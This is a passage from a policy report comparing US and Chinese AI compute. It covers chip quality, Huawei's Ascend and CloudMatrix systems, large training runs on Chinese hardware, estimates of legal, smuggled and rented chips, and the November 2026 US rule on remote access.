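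China would need far fewer chips to match one training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve users. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend only a small share of their research and development compute budgets on the final training runs that produce released models. The rest goes to experiments and other development work.

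Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. One American laboratory has 10 units, close to OpenAI's actual share. It uses 5 for research and development, and 1 of those 5 for its final run (a share chosen for illustration). The cost to China depends on how much of the laboratory it wants to match:

| What China matches | Units needed | Units left for everything else in China |
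|---|---|---|
| The final training run | 1 | 9 |
| All the laboratory's research and development | 5 | 5 |
| The whole laboratory, including its users | 10 | 0 |

A country with a tenth of the compute can train a competitive model, but it will run fewer experiments, support fewer rival laboratories and serve fewer users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make one flagship product but cannot make many products or sell them widely. It argues that export controls therefore do more to limit a country's AI industry than to stop any single training run.

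China has not concentrated its chips in this way. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that dozens of developers were sharing them, in what Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

American chips are spread out too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as part of the reason a fivefold US lead might put China only three to six months behind. Parrack similarly estimates that the US has about nine times China's compute nationally, but that the ratio between leading laboratories is only 3.5. At current growth rates for training compute, a 3.5-fold lead corresponds to about nine months on hardware alone, or four if both countries share algorithms immediately.

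Matching the largest runs will take a growing share of China's compute if those runs keep growing faster than its stock of chips. In the example, matching the final run takes 10% of China's compute. If runs grow fivefold a year and China's stock triples, the share is 28% after two years and 77% after four. This supports the argument in Harithas's CSIS paper that China can match the largest runs for now but may not be able to by 2030. Data centers are already almost large enough for runs that China would struggle to match. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China at the start of the year.

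### When AI systems do the research

Chinese laboratories could get by with fewer chips if AI systems learned to choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or predicting people's preferences. An AI system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and had the same 40 hours of computing time.

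The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert to reach the same score, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. AI systems' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months both before and since.

The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which much frontier research does not. They also measured time on a single chip. A system that is twice as efficient by that measure finishes in half the time, but it would not necessarily need half as many chips for a large experiment.

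A gain like this makes each chip more productive, but it changes the balance between two countries only if one has better AI models for doing research. If their models are equally good, a tenfold lead in compute still gives a tenfold lead in useful experiments. If American laboratories used Opus 5.5 while Chinese ones relied on human experts, the same lead in compute would give a 23-fold lead in useful experiments. That is an upper limit, because Chinese laboratories also have capable models.

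AI researchers also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do. When humans do many of the tasks, they slow down the rest, so extra chips help less. Suppose the two countries have equal numbers of human researchers and equally good AI models, but China can run enough AI researchers to match its human ones and the United States can run ten times as many. Tadepalli's formula gives the United States 2.1 times China's research capacity if AI can do half of the tasks, and 5.5 times if it can do 90% of them. In this model, automation makes a compute lead more valuable, as Parrack and Anthropic expect.

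Tadepalli also asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without new chips. It does in 49% of the simulations, and the result depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If research did accelerate this way, the first country to achieve it could pull far ahead, but a cap on chips would not stop the other from starting the same process later.

However, the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. If the best algorithms work only at large scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, AI researchers in a country short of chips could discover methods that the country cannot fully use. Epoch AI thinks this limit makes runaway progress on fixed compute less likely but still possible. Better training data might get around the limit, because some of the gains from better data may not depend on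 larger training runs.

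## Whether many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones

The lag calculations above and a cap on total compute both count every unit of compute equally. One million H20s and 150,000 H100s would count the same under a cap because they can do the same number of operations per second. But chips also have to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips. If a country's chips spend half their time waiting for data, it gets half the work that its total compute would allow.

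### What processing speed leaves out

Number formats mainly affect training. A total measured in FP8 understates Nvidia's Blackwell chips if developers can train in FP4, which older Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips don't support. It also understates them for the first part of inference, when the model reads the user's request. The difference is smaller when the model writes its answer. The Institute for Progress explains that a Hopper chip can store the model's numbers in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8, which halves the data it has to fetch and gives most of the benefit of FP4. In December 2025 a developer could still reach the frontier without FP4. The institute noted that Google and Anthropic used chips that don't support 4-bit training.

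Memory bandwidth mainly affects inference. Huawei engineers report in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that they confirmed this for Ascend chips by simulating about 10,000 possible designs for a large model.

The links between chips affect both training and inference. In training, the chips have to combine their results after every step. In inference, the links matter when a model is too large for one chip, especially when users want fast answers. Nvidia found that the share of their processing speed that H200s used fell by a factor of 3.5 when it spread a large model over 64 poorly linked chips instead of 8. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that small models lose little or nothing from poor links. Large models also avoid most of the loss if users can wait a little longer.

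### A worked example of the memory limit

A model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up 100 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. To write one token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory and do about 100 billion operations, two for each parameter. The chip speeds below come from Blablová and Rahman.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 |
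|---|---|---|
| Processing speed in 16-bit formats (trillion operations per second) | 752 | 2,250 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per second that the processor could handle | 7,520 | 22,500 |
| Tokens per second that the memory allows | 32 | 80 |

When serving one user, the 910C generates 32 tokens a second and its processor is busy less than 1% of the time, so a processor twice as fast would not increase that rate.

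Serving many users at once makes better use of the processor, because the chip can read the parameters once to generate a token for every user. The 910C could serve up to 235 users this way, each still getting 32 tokens a second, before its processor became the limit. The real number of users is lower, because the chip also has to read a separate stored record of each user's conversation.

Three 910Cs have roughly the same processing speed as one B200. If they split the model between them and could exchange results instantly, they could write up to 96 tokens a second, compared with the B200's 80. The links between the 910Cs are therefore a bigger problem than their memory.

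Developers can also design models to use only selected parts of a long text. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a model that does this and reuses the selection from one layer to the next. In a simulation on Ascend 910Cs, this let the chips generate 27% more tokens in the same time. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, described a similar technique in December 2026 but still called limited computing power the biggest constraint on the company's new M4 model.

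### CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server, which White House officials compared with Nvidia's NVL72, is the clearest attempt to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Each system links its chips, Ascend 910Cs for Huawei and Blackwells for Nvidia, so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for the chip costs, which are calculated from price estimates in Blablová and Rahman's data (about $26,000 for a 910C and $35,000 for a B200).

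| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Processing speed, 16-bit (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Bandwidth of the links between chips (terabytes per second) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
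| Cost of the chips alone | about $10 million | about $2.5 million | about 4 |

Huawei's system has 1.7 times the processing speed of Nvidia's and 2.1 times the bandwidth, both to memory and between chips, so it can move about a quarter more data per operation. That weakens the usual objection that slow memory and slow links severely limit Chinese hardware, at least within a single 384-chip system.

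Each operation costs about 2.4 times as much in chips and uses 2.3 times as much power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the power figure slightly higher, at 2.5 times, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They also count 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back and make the system more complex. Nvidia designed a comparable 256-chip system in 2022 but never put it into production because its many optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

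The comparison also depends on the number format. An NVL72 reaches about 720 thousand trillion operations per second in FP4. A CloudMatrix 384 reaches about 580 thousand trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, its fastest mode, so Huawei's lead disappears wherever developers can use FP4. Peak figures for one system don't measure how much of that speed a real job uses or how often the machine breaks down. As Moolenaar objected, they also don't show how many systems Huawei can build.

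In 2025, RAND extended the comparison to a whole data center, estimating that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s. The estimate matches the ratio of the chips' peak speeds (2,250 ÷ 752 ≈ 3), so it assumes that the larger cluster reaches the same share of its peak speed as the smaller one. At the power use per chip in the table, the Chinese cluster would need about 440 megawatts and the American one about 200.

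China can probably afford the extra power. Energy makes up about 10% of the cost of a typical frontier training cluster, according to Epoch AI data that the Institute for Progress uses. Using 2.3 times as much energy would add about 13% to the total cost. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips, not electricity. Huang's argument that China can use more energy to make up for weaker chips is sound on this point, but China would still need three times as many chips.

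*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports inference results for DeepSeek's R1 model of 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with each user getting at least 20 tokens a second. Relative to peak processing speed, that was better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. Most of the team worked at Huawei, and they compared their own tuned system with other teams' published figures. When they required at least 67 tokens a second for each user, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Experts told the Institute for Progress that commercial services often provide 70 to more than 200 tokens a second, so Huawei's best result is for fairly slow service.

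Customers without Huawei's engineers may do worse. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, July 2026) describes running two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's software and switch off several features that would have increased speed. Hardware faults kept stopping the service under heavy load. The models did eventually produce correct results, matching or beating a reference version on two tests of image understanding.

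### What slow links do to training

Corvino argued that Nvidiana could train frontier models and Huaweiopolis could not, despite their equal total compute. He based this on number formats, memory and the links between chips. His point about number formats holds if developers can train in FP4, but the one about memory largely disappears once the totals are equal. His argument therefore depends mostly on the links.

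In most large training runs, each chip processes its own share of the text and calculates how to adjust the model. The chips then combine their adjustments, and none starts the next step until all of them have the result. Engineers call this synchronous training.

Suppose the arithmetic takes 10 seconds per step and the exchange takes another 2. If the links were half as fast, a step would take 14 seconds instead of 12, so training would take 17% longer. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the chips would still make the same adjustments in the same order and produce the same model.

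Corvino warns that late adjustments can stop training from converging (settling on good parameters). That risk applies to asynchronous training, where chips continue without waiting for one another. In synchronous training, a late adjustment only makes the other chips wait. A broken link can stop the run, but the developer can restart it from a saved copy.

Corvino's claim that adding chips eventually stops helping is better supported. In the example, doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 5 seconds but leaves the exchange at 2, so the step falls from 12 seconds to 7 rather than to 6. No number of chips could bring it below 2. Developers can put off this limit by processing more text in each step, but beyond some point the extra text improves the model little. A country with weaker chips reaches the limit sooner because it needs more of them for the same arithmetic.

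More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 has about 55 failures a day and one of 300,000 has about 164. Small delays also slow larger clusters more, because every chip waits for the slowest one. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that when China Telecom's engineers stopped background tasks from interrupting training, it sped up by 1–2% on 512 chips and 5–10% on 8,192.

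Software errors threaten convergence more than slow links do. One fault that Yu found silently corrupted the model's output as data passed between groups of chips. A similar error during training could ruin the model without stopping the run.

### Training with less communication

Engineers can do a lot to reduce the delays that slow links cause. China Telecom's chips sit in groups, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. Its engineers gave each group a complete copy of the model, so most of the traffic stays on the fast links. Only the combined adjustments to the model travel between groups, and they do so while the chips are still calculating. In tests on the same 1,024 chips, this layout cut the time per step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8, and further software changes, some of them unrelated to the links, cut it to 24.5.

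Large models often consist of many "experts", only a few of which work on each token. When these experts sit on different chips, the chips exchange a lot of data. Huawei changed a smaller model so that its experts were split between only two chips at a time. This and other changes raised the usable share of the chips' peak speed by 35%, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025).

More radical methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. If an exchange takes 2 seconds and happens once every 100 steps, it adds an average of 0.02 seconds per step. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the combined model learns something different from what it would in synchronous training, and developers have to check that it is as good.

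Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, needs less coordination than pretraining. Much of the work is generating answers, which is inference. China Telecom uses one group of chips to generate answers and another to adjust the model. The first group can continue a long task while the model changes, and the system then accounts for any part of the answer an older version wrote. A country with many chips that are good at inference could use them at this stage, even if they were poorly suited to pretraining.

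### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained large models on Chinese chips, but doing so took a great deal of engineering. Blablová and Rahman identify iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. At the peak, Huawei had more than 1,000 engineers working on the project at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

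Huawei's own training run is the best documented. In May 2025 the company reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. Its engineers raised model FLOP utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, from 18.9% on 4,000 chips to 30% on 6,000. They judged the model comparable to DeepSeek's R1.

DeepSeek had less success that year. The Institute for Progress says the Chinese government pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei, and that the company failed to complete a training run as a result, although it owned Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips to train its next major model, V4, and used Huawei's Ascend chips to run it.

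In June 2026 a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the post-training of DeepSeek's V4, the stages that follow pretraining, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but still struggling with training.

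Other developers were also moving training to Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models that month, including GLM-Image, an image generator from Zhipu. GLM-Image is weaker evidence than a leading language model would be, because leading language models usually take far more compute to train.

The largest public training run produced LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released at the end of June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, which 数智前线 identified as Ascends. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and the team never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. Meituan reported scores of 59.5 for LongCat-2.0 and 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of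 software engineering.

This run is strong evidence that large clusters of weak chips can train good models, though it also suggests that they do so inefficiently. 杨 (2026) reported in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the cluster processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which implies 67 trillion useful operations per second per chip. That is 18% of an Ascend 910B's peak speed or 9% of a 910C's. The true share is somewhat higher, because this calculation omits the work of relating each token to earlier ones.

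Corvino wrote that the 910C is slightly worse than Nvidia's H20 for training, even though its peak speed is about five times as high. An H20 running at 40% of its peak would do about 59 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second, not far below what Meituan got from each of its chips. If Meituan used 910Cs, most of their advantage in peak speed disappeared in practice.

Chinese developers have kept using Ascends since then. China Telecom pretrained its 285-billion-parameter Xing 4 model on 8,192 910Cs and was training larger models in November 2026. It released a preview that month without benchmark scores, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to industry sources cited in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode,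 2026).

In July 2026, Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had taken more than half of China's market but had not replaced Nvidia's in frontier training.

### How large the discount is

For most purposes, we can account for lower chip quality by reducing the total compute figure, because weak chips do the same kinds of work as strong ones but waste more of their speed.

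The training discount is large and varies a lot. In DeepSeek's tests, a single 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, about a fifth less than the 76% its specifications imply. Clusters lose more performance than single chips. If a well-run Nvidia cluster uses 40% of its peak speed, which is a reasonable assumption, Huawei's 30% is a discount of a quarter. LongCat's 9% to 18% is a discount of 55% to 78%. A discount of half is a fair working figure for large runs on Chinese chips in 2026, though it should shrink as the software improves. At that rate, matching 100,000 B200s would take 600,000 Ascend 910Cs instead of RAND's 300,000.

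How much discounting Chinese-made chips changes the compute ratio depends on their share of China's stock. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute on paper and half of China's total comes from Ascends. A 50% discount on those chips raises the effective ratio for training to about 13 to 1. If US training compute grows fivefold a year, the discount adds about two months to China's lag. If all of China's chips were Ascends, the ratio would be 20 to 1.

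For inference, the discount for using weaker chips is small when users can wait. Relative to processing speed, Ascends have slightly more memory bandwidth than Blackwells, and Huawei's published results are as good as Nvidia's. The main drawback is the extra engineering and downtime that Yu describes. The discount is larger when very large models must answer quickly. Experts told the Institute for Progress that H200s linked only in groups of eight would typically cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwells for that work. CloudMatrix avoids part of this problem by linking 384 chips, but there is no direct comparison at the same speed.

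Chip quality matters separately from total compute only once adding more chips stops helping, which eventually happens in a single training run. Nobody has publicly shown how many Chinese chips it takes to reach that point. Huaweiopolis has about 450,000 mid-range chips, nine times as many as Meituan used. If they worked as efficiently as Meituan's, they could provide about 26 times LongCat-2.0's training compute in 100 days. Corvino may be right that the links between chips couldn't keep up at that size, but the training runs so far do not show this.

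## How much compute China has and how it gets it

Under a cap, an estimate of China's compute would determine whether China had exceeded the legal limit. This report has so far used ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk published two counts on consecutive days in 2026, and both came to about that number. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies own or rent, while Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that would take.

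### Counting the chips

Zakaria counted four sources of supply, up to about the start of 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

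Zakaria also presents 1.8 to 4.8 million as a 90% range, but its ends equal the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. China's total would reach them only if all four figures were at the bottom of their ranges or all four were at the top. If the four errors are unrelated, a 90% range for the total is about 2.2 to 4 million. That calculation takes the separate ranges at face value, though, and Zakaria claims to be confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

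According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations). An H100 does about one petaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so if officials used that format, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. If they used 8-bit arithmetic, it had only half as many.

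### Counting the work

Corvino started with inference, estimating that serving all AI users in China, plus foreign users of Chinese services, takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. The largest share, about 50,000, serves companies that build AI models into their own software. He got that number by estimating American demand, partly from what OpenAI has disclosed about its biggest customers, and assuming Chinese demand is 40% as large. The roughly 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 in total, because a few short questions a day take very little computing. He is least sure of the 45,000 he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

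Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, such as at night. Corvino assumed that they are in use 55% of the time, which raises the estimate from 237,000 to 431,000.

For training, he began with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He added 50%, because he thinks Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and scaled the result up to cover all Chinese developers and their experiments. That came to 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that is used for training four months a year and runs 80% of that time provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 chips for training, and about 558,000 for training and inference together.

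Corvino got from 558,000 to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. The rest are in transit, in new data centers that are not fully running, in reserve, or waiting for the next training run. If 10% were in use, the total would be 5.6 million, and if 30% were, it would be 1.9 million.

The two writers' agreement is weak evidence, even though they used mostly different data and did not compare results until both had finished. Corvino's answer depends largely on the 20% figure, which he took from conversations and from the range other people commonly propose. Nobody can judge what share of China's chips are in use without some idea of how many there are. Corvino says both writers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

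Corvino also appears to count some idle chips twice. His figure of 558,000 chips already includes inference chips that are idle at night and training chips that are idle between runs, and dividing by 20% allows for idle chips again. About 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment (237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training). Dividing that number by 20% instead gives 1.4 million, half his published total.

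His 20% also describes chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented, and a company that rents chips has little reason to leave four-fifths of them unused. It is fairer to compare Corvino's corrected 1.4 million with the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. These are still fairly close, but the corrected figure would be 2.7 million at 10% use and 0.9 million at 30%.

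### Legal imports and Chinese chips

Legal imports are the easiest source to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. By Zakaria's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China for about a year, add about half that amount. Another 319,000 A100s and A800s add about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and AMD's chips add about 22,000.

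These figures leave out the H200s that Chinese companies ordered in 2026. Under the January rule, the United States could allow 0.9 to 2 million of them, which would make the legal total three to five times as large. BIS would at least know about these chips because it licenses their sale.

Chinese-made chips are harder to count. Huawei's Ascend chips make up 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500. Cambricon adds 44,000, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin add about 26,000 each. Zakaria thinks the sales figures are fairly good because they come largely from company reports, and expects them to improve as more of these firms go public.

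The conversion to H100-equivalents is the weaker part because it uses advertised speeds. If Chinese chips were counted at half their advertised speed, the working discount for large training runs, the total would fall by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, which equals Zakaria's estimate for smuggling. Officials would have to decide whether a cap should count a chip's advertised speed or the speed it reaches in practice.

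### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two separate estimates, one from chips that went missing outside China and one from chips on sale inside it.

To estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China, Epoch collected indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The chips alleged to be diverted or missing total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for roughly 250,000 of that. The larger is the US government's case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch reduced the total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling.

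The second adjustment matters most. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of the trade, partly because roughly that share of tax evasion and corporate fraud comes to light. Each chip found therefore counts as four. But the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and at 10% each chip found would count as ten. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

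For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, and Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

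Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Averaging produces a narrower range than either original, which is reasonable only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. But they use some of the same cases, and Epoch cannot tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale also appear in the Supermicro indictment, so the range should probably be somewhat wider.

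Epoch's median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, mainly because they disagree about which chips were smuggled in 2025. Epoch estimates 280,000 chips for that year and ChinaTalk 216,000. But Epoch thinks about half of its 280,000 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so its total for the year is 480,000 H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 312,000.

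Epoch also estimates that legal imports and Chinese production add up to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which brings its total for chips inside China to about 1.9 million. This is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria took many of the sales figures from Epoch.

More recent evidence suggests that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Including each chip's share of server power, that is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if they are all Blackwells (about 2 kilowatts each), or about 1.2 million if they are all H100s (about 1.3 kilowatts each). Either would be far above Epoch's median, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

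The 1.5 gigawatts comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, but the article also uses public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. Prices are better evidence, because servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what AI servers cost.

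Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. In the cases Epoch collected, $1 billion bought roughly 44,000 to 56,000 H100-equivalents, so $11 billion would buy about 480,000 to 620,000. That is at least as much as Epoch's estimate for all of 2025. But some of these servers could contain H200s that BIS had licensed, so the statistics alone don't prove that all of them were smuggled.

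### Rented chips

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. Zakaria listed the data centers abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, gave each a range of sizes, and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. ByteDance's cluster in Johor matters most, followed by Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

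Estimates of how much compute China rents from American cloud companies vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million, so this range implies that Chinese customers use between 4% and 56% of the total. There is little public evidence to narrow it. Analysts can add up known contracts, but many contracts are secret and some cloud companies are private.

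Nine million is very unlikely. It would be twice what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025. Even at $2 an hour per H100, renting that many would cost about $158 billion a year, while Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At the same hourly price, the 1 million in Zakaria's count would cost about $18 billion a year, which the largest Chinese internet companies could afford.

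Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. A reader objected that this delay should hardly matter, since during training the chips exchange results mostly with one another, inside the data center. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. If the reader is right, a count of China's training compute should include rented chips, especially since many of them are newer and faster than anything Chinese companies can legally buy.

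### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) says its new rule on remote access will stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its limits on shipments.

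The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within other countries, if the sender knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

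"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the compute at data centers that operate as a linked network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large system across buildings. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

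The rule separately requires a license for exports to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, whether or not the customer is Chinese. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

Chinese companies can still rent from data centers below the threshold, but they would need about 1,350 of them to get the 1 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. A larger gap is in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers and use them from abroad, since chips that never leave the country are not exported. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees.

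The rule's effect on China's total will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how it treats existing data centers. The threat of future restrictions matters most to operators that want to buy more American chips. Some may challenge the rule, because BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier data center deals.

Companies reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for some data centers. Nanos and colleagues also relay reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If these reports are right, ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million could be well out of date by mid-2027.

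The rule is a step toward controlling totals, though it sets no national limit. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described restrictions on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing how much compute a country accumulates and how the country uses it. License applications should give BIS better information about who rents which chips, which it would need to enforce a cap that counted rented chips.

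### The compute ratio

In a December 2026 study linked to the Institute for Progress's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, Pilz and Khan estimate that the US has about 11 times as much compute as China when counted by location, and about 8 times as much when counted by user. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that rentals can explain most of the difference. Adding 1 million rented H100-equivalents to the 1.8 million inside China raises China's total by 56%, which would cut the US lead from 11 times to about 7 times if the US total stayed the same.

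| Estimate | Date | How it counts | US ÷ China | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, with 16 million for the US | Early 2026 | Chips in China; chips US cloud companies own | 9 | 11% |
| The same, with rented chips | Early 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies use | 5.7 | 18% |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan, AI Frontiers | April 2026 | Total compute | 9 to 12 | 8% to 11% |
| Epoch AI, from customs records | 2022 to 2026 | By location | 7 | 14% |
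| Wang | November 2026 | Total capacity | 7 | 14% |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | By location | 11 | 9% |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | By user | 8 | 12.5% |

Most of these estimates are within a factor of two of one another, which is close for something so hard to count, but not close enough to show whether China is above or below a 10% ceiling. Even the two that count both countries' compute by location, from Epoch and from Pilz and Khan, are on opposite sides of 10%.

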